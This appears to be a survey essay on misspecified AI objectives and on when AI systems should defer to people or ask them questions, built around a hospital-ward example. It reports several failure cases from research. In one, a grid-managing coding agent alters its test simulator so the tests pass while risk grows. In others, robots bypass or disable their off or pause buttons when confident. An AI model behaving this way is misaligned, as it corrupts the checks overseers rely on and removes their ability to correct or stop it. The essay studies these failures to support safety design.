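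If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the machine's list will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could lower one a little more and use the freed resources to raise an attribute on its list.

That final state need not be terrible, so the main theorem gives the conditions under which it must be. Choose any level of utility *u*, however low, and consider the states that are both possible and at least that good:

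{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

Here *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 means there are enough resources for state *s*. If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every *u*, then any objective that omits an attribute will eventually push utility down to *u* or lower, provided an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If the set is not compact for some *u*, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete objective.

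The proof starts with the state that scores best on the machine's list among all states with utility of at least *u*. From there, the machine can raise its score further by lowering an omitted attribute and raising a listed one. No state with utility of at least *u* scores that high, so the new state must have utility below *u*. A machine that keeps raising its score as far as possible will end up in such states.

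Compactness roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually have this effect. If every hour of nursing were equally valuable, the total would be 12 however the hours were divided, and leaving company off the list would do no harm. The condition on the floor explains the difference between the two versions of the ward. The floor is zero hours in both, but zero hours has a value of zero under a square root and causes an infinite loss under a logarithm.

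Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but can include only two of these in the objective. Utility rises at first, levels off and then drops, and the system eventually does net harm whichever two they include.

The theorem covers a machine that pursues a fixed objective without limit, but it doesn't show how soon the harm begins. It also assumes that the attributes compete for resources. If a nurse could keep a patient company while doing routine checks, a system that increased checks might also provide more company, even though nobody had asked for it.

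### Holding the rest still, or revising the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is to make the machine leave every unlisted attribute unchanged, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. On the ward, the system would have to keep eight hours for company and could only divide the other four between treatment and checks. If treatment started with one hour and checks with three, the system would give them two each, raising the true value from 5.56 to 5.66, but it could never reach 6. The larger difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that the machine must avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has told it about.

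The second remedy is for a person to check the state of the world at regular intervals, then give the machine a new objective or switch it off. This guarantees nothing if the machine may do whatever raises its score, because it might destroy a great deal of something unlisted for a tiny gain in score. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning it takes from unlisted attributes only what it uses to improve the listed ones.

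The person should then list the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most extra utility per unit of resources. Near the current state, any efficient increase in the score also increases utility. When the ward spends two hours each on treatment and checks and eight on company, a little more time is worth 0.35 an hour for treatment or checks and 0.18 for company, so the person lists treatment and checks. When each task gets four hours, more time is worth 0.25 an hour for all three, so she switches the machine off. She can do this only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for her to react and defers to her when she does.

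Combining the remedies works better than using either alone. If the person lists only the most and least sensitive attributes in each round, and the machine leaves everything else unchanged, the process converges on the best possible state.

This is a good argument for revising objectives, but it helps less with undiscovered goals. The person in the model knows what she cares about, even though she can't put it all into the objective. A design team that has never thought about company for the dying can't calculate the sensitivity for that goal. Somebody would have to notice patients dying alone, and the team would have to hear about it in time to revise the objective.

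### What later work has confirmed or qualified

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) discusses when maximising a proxy (an imperfect stand-in for what someone really wants) is harmful, and suggests that such cases pose problems for applying decision theory. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth finds Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result insightful but objects that their proxies all ignore at least one attribute. A simplified objective could instead include everything people care about but weigh it crudely.

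Cross and colleagues show that listing every attribute does not remove the danger. A machine with a complete list will avoid waste, because it will end at a point where no attribute can rise without another falling. But if its weights are wrong, it could end at any such point, including the worst. On the ward, every division that uses all 12 hours is such a point. If the system valued an hour of treatment at 100 times an hour of anything else, it would spend all 12 hours on treatment, for a true value of √12, or about 3.5. That is worse than the 4.9 from leaving company off the list.

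*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives another example of a small error in weights. An agent can reach a valuable final goal through a stepping stone. Its objective wrongly gives the stepping stone a twentieth of the final reward. Moving on to the final goal commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state, so it scores more by staying on the stepping stone forever.

Maximizing an objective can be disastrous even if the objective is right about almost every outcome. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. If the system values the other three settings correctly but gives the crash the highest value, it will choose the crash. With 20 such switches there are more than a million settings, and an error in the value of just one could be enough to cause a disaster. Cross and colleagues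 prove that such objectives exist but do not estimate how often training would produce one, and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information designers would have to supply to make a very capable system safe. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour does little harm, and catastrophe comes from the system's competence. They imagine a coding agent that runs an energy grid and must reduce the number of outages. Most outages happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator that tests its code, and the tests keep passing while the risk of a severe blackout grows.

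Their bound on the information needed is

bits of information ≥ *D* / *p*

where *p* is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest. *D* measures the gap between acceptable performance and what an agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary objective. They argue that the requirement is prohibitive, because describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and designers might need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first is out of reach.

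The size of this bound depends heavily on assumptions that are hard to check. If acceptable performance is 0.5, an arbitrary objective achieves 0.01, and *p* is one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. Designers could easily supply that much, but they might need more, since the bound is only a minimum. The basic version also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, although Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes.

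Other work shows that strongly pursuing an imperfect objective is not always harmful. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of experiments, further pursuit of the proxy eventually reduced the true reward. This figure comes from artificial tasks rather than real settings such as hospitals, but it suggests that such declines are common, though not inevitable.

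The harm also depends on the kind of error in the system's score. Suppose the score is the true value plus an error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that selecting for higher scores does not reduce true value if the errors are independent of it and light-tailed, meaning very large errors are extremely rare. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as the tails get heavier, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. An omitted goal that competes for resources breaks the independence condition, as on the ward, where the highest-scoring plans take the most time from dying patients.

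### Stopping optimisation early

If optimisation becomes harmful only after a certain point, the simplest precaution is to stop before that point. Early stopping means ending the optimisation of a plan or policy while better-scoring ones are still available. It is a separate decision from when to stop looking for goals.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for this. Picture the machine's objective and the true objective as two arrows, each pointing in the direction that improves it fastest, and suppose the designers are confident that the angle between the arrows is no more than *θ*. The machine first moves along its own arrow. When it reaches the limit of what is possible, it has to turn and move along that limit, at some angle *φ* to its arrow. In the worst case, the true arrow lies on the far side, at an angle of *φ* + *θ* to the movement. The movement cannot reduce the true objective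 as long as

*φ* + *θ* ≤ 90°, or equivalently cos *φ* ≥ sin *θ*

The designers can measure cos *φ* without knowing the true objective, because it is the machine's current rate of improvement as a share of the fastest possible rate. They stop the machine when cos *φ* falls below sin *θ*. That means stopping at about 17% of the fastest rate if they think the objective could be wrong by 10°, and at 50% if they think it could be wrong by 30°.

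The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but agents lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule stops the machine as soon as further action would set back any possible true objective, even though that action would still advance most of them.

The rule also needs a trustworthy value of *θ*. If the true angle is larger than the designers think, the rule can permit as much harm as unrestrained optimisation. This is a problem for a team with undiscovered goals, because the team would be estimating how wrong its list is from what is on the list. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that expert judgements of the true reward could help. For example, ward staff could compare finished plans and might reject one for a reason they would not have thought to mention in an interview.

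### Choosing among ordinary plans

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, chooses at random among high-scoring options instead of always taking the best one. It starts with a base distribution, such as the plans that experienced ward managers would write, ranks the plans by score, and samples from the best fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact definition that also covers ties at the cutoff, where the tied plans share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

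The quantilizer limits the harm because it makes no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans, and ten would be disastrous for a reason nobody listed. If *q* is 10%, the system picks at random from the 1,000 highest-scoring plans. Even if all ten disastrous plans are in that group, the chance of picking one is only 1%, whereas a system that always picked the highest-scoring plan might be certain to pick a disastrous one.

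*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this approach as appealing because designers can trust a class of actions without having to trust each one. But it warns that lowering the fraction seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the ward example, cutting *q* to 1% raises the largest possible risk to 10%. At 0.1%, the system chooses from ten plans, and all ten could be the disastrous ones.

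Small risks also accumulate. With *q* at 10% and a fresh choice each night, a 1% nightly risk grows to 97% over a year. Choosing at random from all the managers' plans would carry a yearly risk of 31%. The quantilizer therefore suits a few important choices better than thousands of routine ones, unless its base distribution is extremely safe.

The drawback of quantilization is that it rules out plans that no manager would have written, including any brilliant ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect weaker optimisation to be worth the significant loss of performance. Another problem arises if the system can modify itself or build other agents, because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers.

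Marklund and colleagues are more favourable towards limits of this kind. They show that, under fairly mild conditions, some combination of a simple objective and limited optimisation does better than the best uninformed behaviour. They call this result "Goldilocks' law". The proof shows that a suitable amount of optimisation exists but gives designers no way to find it in practice. Their method penalises a system's average departure from a base policy, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that an average penalty does not fix heavy-tailed errors. Such a penalty can allow a large increase in the probability of a few very rare actions, whereas a quantilizer would cap that increase.

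### Penalties on side effects

An impact penalty lets the machine choose freely but charges it for changing the world. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe it, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017 to measure impact by comparing how the world is likely to turn out with the machine and how it would have turned out if the machine had never existed. The machine then maximises

score − *λ* × impact

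where *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Nobody has to know which goals are missing, provided that harm to them shows up as a change that the machine can measure.

Suppose the ward starts with two, two and eight hours, and the system pays a penalty of *λ* for every hour it takes from its usual use. At first, the system's score rises by about 0.35 per hour moved. This rate falls to 0.25 when each task has four hours and to 0.20 when company has none. A penalty of 0.25 an hour therefore makes the system stop at the best division. With a penalty of 0.20, it takes every hour of company from the dying patients, and with a penalty of 0.36, it changes nothing. The designers could choose 0.25 reliably only if they knew roughly what the omitted goal was worth.

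The choice of what counts as impact is just as important. If the system were penalized only for moving nurses' hours, it could schedule the noisiest checks for 3 a.m. without penalty, as long as everyone's hours stayed the same. But a penalty on every change would also discourage the changes the hospital wanted.

Later proposals are more selective. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues penalise a machine for making states of the world harder to reach, so the penalty is smaller for actions that people can reverse. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli penalise changes in how well the machine could pursue a range of other goals. This can indirectly test for side effects, because an action that wrecks a room will probably alter many of the things a machine could do there.

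### Preserving people's power to pursue their goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give the machine an objective based on people's own ability to get what they might want. The machine makes no attempt to learn which goals people actually have, because, in their view, preferences change and behaviour does not identify them. It considers a wide range of possible goals and, for each one, estimates the probability *V* that the person could achieve it. The person's power, in bits, is

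*W* = log₂ Σ *V* ^*ζ*

where the sum covers all the possible goals and *ζ* is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. With *ζ* = 2, a patient who can be sure of getting a drink, a phone call, a visit or some quiet, whichever she chooses, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If each request works only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and she has none.

The machine's overall objective also strongly favours people with little power. If one person loses their last bit of power, no gain to somebody who already has at least one bit can make up for it. The machine maximises only "softly", favouring high-scoring actions without always choosing the best. Heitzig and Potham include this because their measure may have left out some aspect of power.

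Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated person, who wanted to reach a square behind a locked door. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a very simple case. Heitzig and Potham say the approach still needs independent attempts to break it and tests with real people in safety-critical settings.

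In their own analysis, Heitzig and Potham find several possible drawbacks. The machine might give people false expectations about each other if that led to better results. It might increase its own power more than people's, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, and it might also disable its pause button if it considered itself very helpful. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether all of these effects are undesirable, because these effects occur only when they increase total human power by the machine's measure.

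The measure also works poorly for affected parties who can't act. Suppose a patient is unconscious and her future is already certain. If each possible outcome meets exactly one of her possible goals, then exactly one goal will be met, so her power is log₂ 1 = 0 whether she is comfortable or in agony. The machine may still protect her if she is likely to recover, because its objective counts future power, but it has much less reason to keep a dying patient company.

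### Keeping a way back

All these methods restrict how a system acts. Another approach is to act in ways that people can reverse, such as by running the trials and pilots that Cassel recommends in his essay for the Lifeboat Foundation.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explain why the ability to reverse a decision is valuable, using the example of whether to develop a natural area. Developers who wait can still build later, but those who build now can't restore the area if they learn that it was worth more untouched. Comparing the average benefits and costs of building now ignores this difference, so it makes irreversible development look better than it is. The value of being able to use later information is a form of option value, and it exists even for someone indifferent to risk.

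Suppose a group of hospitals is considering the nursing system for all its wards. There is a 70% chance that the launch would be worth 100 and a 30% chance that some undiscovered goal would make it worth −150, in units that combine money and harm. Launching everywhere is worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25

Now suppose a pilot on one ward costs 10 and always reveals the problem if there is one. The hospitals launch only when the pilot finds nothing wrong, so the plan is worth

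0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60

If the pilot reveals the problem only half the time, 15% of the original probability still leads to a bad launch:

0.7 × 100 − 0.15 × 150 − 10 = 37.5

Even this unreliable pilot is better than launching immediately. It would be worth running as long as it had at least a 22% chance of revealing the problem, assuming it never raised a false alarm. A pilot that always revealed the problem but wrongly flagged a good system one time in ten would be worth 53.

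The pilot matters because a bad launch is so hard to undo. If the hospitals could withdraw a failing system after losing only 20, launching everywhere right away would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, slightly more than running a perfect pilot first.

Real pilots miss problems for at least two reasons. First, some goals matter only at scale. One ward might cope by borrowing nurses from its neighbours, but that can't work once every ward follows the same system. Second, a weak or restricted system may not do what a stronger one would. *Embedded Agency* notes that different forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, and that failures involving an adversary are particularly hard to observe at low levels. A pilot of a weak or restricted system is therefore poor evidence about a much more capable successor.

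David Collingridge described a related difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it fairly easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the hospitals' case, the system might be easy to remove in its first month, before anyone has noticed what it does to dying patients. Two years later, relatives' complaints have made the problem obvious, but the people who used to plan the shifts have left, and new wards have opened with staffing levels that only the system can manage.

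Collingridge recommended favouring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. The hospitals could keep a few experienced planners, run the old method one week a month and refuse contracts that make withdrawal expensive. Being able to withdraw after losing 20 instead of 150 is worth 0.3 × 130 = 39 to them, so they could reasonably spend up to 39 to keep that option.

### People who are waiting

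Caution also harms people if the system is good, because patients who would have received faster treatment go without it while the hospitals run a pilot. Suppose a good system would deliver its benefit of 100 evenly over five years, and the pilot delays it by one year. The benefit then falls to 80. The perfect pilot is still worth 46, but the one that detects the problem half the time is worth 23.5, slightly less than launching everywhere immediately.

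The objection applies to the other precautions too. In a real hospital, losing the 10% to 44% of reward that early stopping gave up would mean that somebody missed treatment. An impact penalty can also lead the machine to leave existing harm in place, because it penalizes changes to the world but not inaction. With a penalty of 0.36 an hour, the ward would continue to spend only two hours a night on urgent treatment.

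Waiting also causes permanent harm to some people. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours delay because the natural area will still be there next year, but a patient who needs treatment tonight may die without it. The hospitals should therefore count permanent losses from waiting as well as from acting. A long pilot is hard to justify if it mostly postpones a benefit and is unlikely to reveal a problem.

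They can often reduce the conflict by starting to help while they learn. On the ward that spends two, two and eight hours, the system could move one more hour each week from company to the other tasks, while staff and relatives watched for problems. The first four moves would be improvements. If nobody noticed a problem until the sixth, the true value would have fallen only from 6 to 5.9, and the ward could restore the hours the following night. Somebody might still have died alone by then, so it would be better to start the changes on nights when no patient is close to death.

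## Can an AI system decide for itself when to ask about goals?

If an AI system has a realistic idea of what it might be getting wrong and can reach somebody who knows the answer, it can decide for itself when to ask. The hospitals need the ward's system to do this because no design team can be present every time the system assigns an hour of nursing. It will regularly have to choose between acting on its best guess and interrupting someone.

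Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt*, a guideline for designers of AI products, recommends that a system ask, or do less, when it is uncertain about a user's goals. For example, an assistant that isn't sure whom to phone could ask "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?", which may bother the user less than a call to the wrong Bill. The guideline doesn't set a threshold for how uncertain the system must be before it does either. Research on assistance games, in which a machine serves a person's goals without fully knowing them, offers a way to calculate one.

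### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a very simple assistance game. A robot has a plan, but it doesn't know how much the plan is worth to the person it serves. It can do one of three things:

- carry out the plan at once, bypassing the person
- tell the person about the plan and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off
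- switch itself off, which is worth zero

A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to bypass the person who can switch it off, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. If the robot is instead trying to serve that person and is unsure what she wants, it has a reason to wait for her decision.

Suppose a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Carrying it out at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot waits for someone who always judges correctly, she will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. Asking her is therefore worth up to 6 more than acting at once. The original game subtracts nothing for using her attention, but if using it reduced the total value by more than 6, the robot should go ahead without her.

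In general, if *U* is the plan's value to the person and she always judges correctly, then

gain from waiting = min { E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }

The first quantity, 7 in the example, is the advantage of waiting over switching off. The second, 6, is the advantage of waiting over acting at once. The robot compares waiting with the better of the two alternatives, so its gain from waiting is the smaller quantity. Neither quantity can be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same reasoning is behind the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. Here, the information is the person's decision.

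The result depends on a link between her decision and the plan's value. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, her decision would give the robot no information about that value. Waiting would then be worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to act at once.

Real people fall somewhere in between. If she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, she will stop a tenth of the good plans and allow a tenth of the bad ones. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 6 = 5.7. Waiting is better than acting at once as long as she is wrong less than about 46% of the time.

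Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

P(she allows the plan) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*))

A larger *β* means a less reliable person. With *β* = 5, she would stop the good plan about 12% of the time but allow the bad one only about 2%, and waiting would be worth about 6.1. The model probably overestimates her reliability when a disaster is hard to recognise. A ward manager may check a schedule very carefully and still approve one that leaves dying patients alone, because nobody has told her that it does.

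### Deferring too little or too much

The robot's reason to wait shrinks as it becomes more confident. The table uses the same possible values, 10 and −20, with different estimates of the chance that the plan is good:

| Robot's estimate that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
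| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With the fallible judge, the robot stops waiting once its estimate reaches about 95%. This raises a serious objection to relying on uncertainty for safety, because a system will stop deferring once it calculates that it has learned enough, even if the person still wants to stop it.

When the estimate is accurate, bypassing the person may be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But if the robot estimates 99% and the true figure is 70%, it will bypass the person and get 1 on average, when waiting for her would have been worth 5.7. The robot's overconfidence then also prevents the person from correcting it.

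In the game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of new information. The paper also notes that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed there and then decide for itself.

An obvious remedy is to make the robot permanently less certain. For a robot whose estimate of the plan's value follows a bell curve, with average *μ* and variance *σ*²,

gain from waiting = *σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess)

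where *r* measures how strongly her decision responds to the plan's value. Raising *σ*² makes waiting more attractive, but it also makes the robot less useful. A very uncertain robot has trouble choosing which plan to propose. If it treats good evidence about her preferences as nearly worthless, it will suggest plans she has to reject, and each rejection leaves her with nothing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy report of a customer's preferences. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Making it more uncertain than that gave it a stronger reason to wait but lowered the value it produced, especially when it had more plans to choose from. Designers therefore can't exaggerate the robot's doubt without making it less useful. They should probably add a safeguard that the robot can't disable if they need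 the off switch to work even when the robot is wrongly confident.

Undiscovered goals cause a different problem. Suppose the ward's system has never represented company for dying patients as something that could matter, so every value it considers possible for its new schedule is positive. P(*U* < 0) is then zero, and so is the gain from waiting. The system has no reason to consult anyone, even though its calculation is correct given the goals it represents. To have a reason to ask, it needs to assign some probability to harm that it can't yet describe.

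### REVOIR

A robot that asks for permission learns only whether one plan is acceptable. Language-based assistants can ask more specific questions, and they can also learn from a user who corrects them afterwards. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, extend assistance games to conversations of this kind. Their method, REVOIR, came out in September 2026 and requires no extra training. At each turn, it works like this:

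1. A language model reads the conversation and proposes several things the user might mean. It scores how well each one fits what the user has said, and the scores serve as weights. Together these make up the assistant's belief about the user's intent.
2. The assistant estimates the value of asking. It drafts some questions, picks a possible intent, simulates the answer that a user with that intent would give, and updates the weights. It then estimates how well it could act with that answer. It averages over possible intents and answers and subtracts what the question and answer would cost the user in effort.
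3. It estimates the value of acting now by scoring a proposed action against each possible intent. If the user can correct the action afterwards, it adds the expected benefit of a second attempt.
4. It asks a question only if asking has the higher value.

In outline, the two quantities are

value of asking = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question − cost of the answer

value of acting = expected reward now − cost of the action + expected reward after a correction − cost of the correction

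Suppose a nurse tells an assistant to book the family room for Friday. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that she means the afternoon and 40% that she means the evening. The right booking is worth 1 point, the wrong one is worth 0, and a question and its answer together subtract 0.1.

If the booking is final, acting now is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If the nurse can correct a wrong booking at a cost of 0.1, acting now is worth

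0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96

so it should book the afternoon and let her change it if necessary. But if the assistant would also tell the relatives the wrong time, a correction might cost 0.5. Acting is then worth only 0.8, and the assistant should ask after all. It should act first whenever a correction costs less than 0.25. That is two and a half times the cost of asking, because she would need to make a correction only 40% of the time.

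This is a small version of Cassel's advice to learn from reversible action. It works only if someone notices the mistake and can report it. REVOIR also considers the burden on the user, which may leave out other people. If the relatives arrive to find the room occupied, most of the inconvenience is theirs, while the nurse may need only a few seconds to correct the booking, so an assistant that counted only her effort would act too readily.

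### How well it worked

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. Another language model simulated the user and had access to the intended meaning of each question. They compared REVOIR with methods including ReAct, a common way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. ReAct does not explicitly estimate how useful a question would be.

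REVOIR's answers were more accurate than those of the ReAct agents. Two methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty came close to REVOIR's accuracy when the assistant's answer was final, but with GPT-5.4-mini they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR relied on their corrections. In the comparison that directly measured total clarifications (questions and corrections combined), which used a small Llama model, REVOIR needed fewer than every other method.

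The ReAct agents asked very few questions, and generally fewer when the researchers raised their reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model do more computation before it responds. Above the "low" setting, GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification, while its accuracy improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra computation to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask. They tested mostly small, inexpensive models, so the largest ones may behave differently. Still, a designer can't assume that a model that reasons longer will be better at noticing when it needs to ask.

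The second test, ADAPT, involved cooking tasks in a text-based simulated home with over 230 objects. An agent might have to prepare an omelette without knowing the user's preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score was the share of those preferences that the result satisfied.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| A model fine-tuned to ask questions | 44% | about 5 times as many as REVOIR with examples |
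| REVOIR without examples of other users | 49.5–51.5% | about a tenth as many as an agent that always asks |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56.0–58.8% | about a fifth as many as the fine-tuned model |

The lower figure in each range is for user types whose preferences did not appear in the examples or fine-tuning data. REVOIR's lead is fairly impressive because it had to ask all its questions before planning, while the other agents could ask as they worked.

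Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about as many preferences as the agent that always asked, but with them it satisfied about six percentage points more. Part of its lead therefore seems to come from knowing what other users wanted, not just from asking better questions. This supports Cassel's point that discoveries from earlier projects can help with the present one. Even the best version left more than 40% of the preferences unsatisfied, though some of those failures could have come from poor planning rather than missing information.

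REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one. A design team might undervalue a first interview with the night cleaners for the same reason. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call estimating several steps at once an important next task.

### Putting a price on a question

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) describes a simpler method. The agent estimates the value of the information each available question would provide, then subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value and repeats the process until no question is worth the penalty. The usual alternative is to ask until the agent reaches a confidence threshold, such as 90%, which designers have to choose separately for each task and each penalty.

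A threshold also doesn't account for the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested this with a version of Twenty Questions in which the agent had to guess either one of 100 animals or one of 15 diseases. A correct animal was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis 10, and each question subtracted 0.05 in both games. Their agent kept asking about diseases for several rounds after the threshold method had stopped.

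They say their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which also covered choosing flights and shopping online. But it did poorly when questions were expensive. These are its results with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing games:

| Price of a question | Dong and colleagues' method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
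| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.00 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the agent did worse than the best alternative, which was to ask nothing. An agent with accurate beliefs could not do worse than that on average, because it would ask only when it expected the answer to be worth more than the penalty. The result therefore suggests that the agent overestimated the value of its questions, unless it was just unlucky. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. If an agent misjudges its own uncertainty, using the right formula won't correct the mistake.

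The method is narrower than REVOIR. It chooses from a fixed set of actions and closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, and doesn't account for whether the user could correct an action later. The fixed set keeps the test controlled, but it prevents users from answering with a possibility that the designers omitted.

### Rewarding questions that reveal the goal

A model can also learn to ask before anyone deploys it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, whose work appeared in June 2026, trained a small language model to advise a larger agent on when to question a user. During training, they rewarded it according to how far each exchange raised the probability that the model gave to the user's true goal:

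reward = log P(true goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(true goal | conversation)

They divide both terms by the length of the goal's description so that long descriptions don't distort the reward. The reward is zero for asking nothing and can be negative for a question that only adds distracting material.

Deng and colleagues also designed the simulated user to give useful details only when asked specific, relevant questions. If it had revealed the goal in response to any question, the model could have earned a high reward by asking something vague.

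They trained the questioner on retail tasks from τ-Bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, and tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Across five agents, the average success rate was 23.6% with no questions and 27.3% with the trained questioner, which asked about 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate slightly from the no-question level, to 23.0%.

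In one experiment, an agent received the user's full instructions at the start, so it had nothing to clarify. It succeeded 18.0% of the time, compared with 15.4% on vague instructions and 17.8% with the trained questioner. The questioner therefore provided nearly all the benefit of clearer instructions. Most of this agent's failures had other causes that more questions would not have fixed.

As Deng and colleagues raised the limit on how many questions the questioner could ask, the success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or declined. They think excessive questions fill the conversation with irrelevant material that distracts the agent. If so, an extra question can make the agent less likely to succeed even when the user is happy to answer it.

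Information gain measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty, while REVOIR and the method from Dong and colleagues measure how much it improves the result. The two measures can differ greatly. If a guest is equally likely to want tea or coffee, asking which removes one bit of uncertainty. If there is a 1% chance that the guest has a nut allergy, asking about it removes only 0.08 bits on average, although a wrong guess could be fatal. An agent that chose questions only by information gain would ask about the drink first.

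Training against a known goal also raises a problem for discovering unknown ones. Deng and colleagues could reward useful questions because the benchmark gave them each user's true goal, but nobody could calculate that reward for a goal the designers had never heard of.

### Goals that seem too obvious to mention

People often leave goals out of a request because they assume those goals will be met anyway. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and see the city centre on the way. A guide that plans a metro trip would satisfy the request but might disappoint the tourist.

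A nurse might tell a delivery robot to take a drug from the pharmacy to bed four. She assumes every route passes the nurses' station, where a colleague checks the label, so she doesn't mention the check. But the robot can use a service lift that opens beside the bed, bypassing the nurses' station.

Tulli and colleagues call such an unavoidable point a bottleneck. Their method looks for bottlenecks in the user's picture of the task, because those are the places she would not think to mention:

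1. The robot considers several pictures of the building that the nurse might have in mind.
2. For each one, it finds the points that every route to the goal must pass through.
3. It checks whether a single plan could include all of them. If so, it follows that plan without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, it asks about the points it can't reach at all, since it needs those answers whatever else it learns. It then chooses further questions to keep the expected number as low as possible.
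5. It stops once it has a plan that is sure to satisfy her unstated requirements, or knows that no such plan exists.

The robot goes past the nurses' station if it can, and asks whether the stop matters if the corridor is closed. The nurse only has to recognise the requirement when the robot mentions it, which is usually easier than listing all her assumptions in advance.

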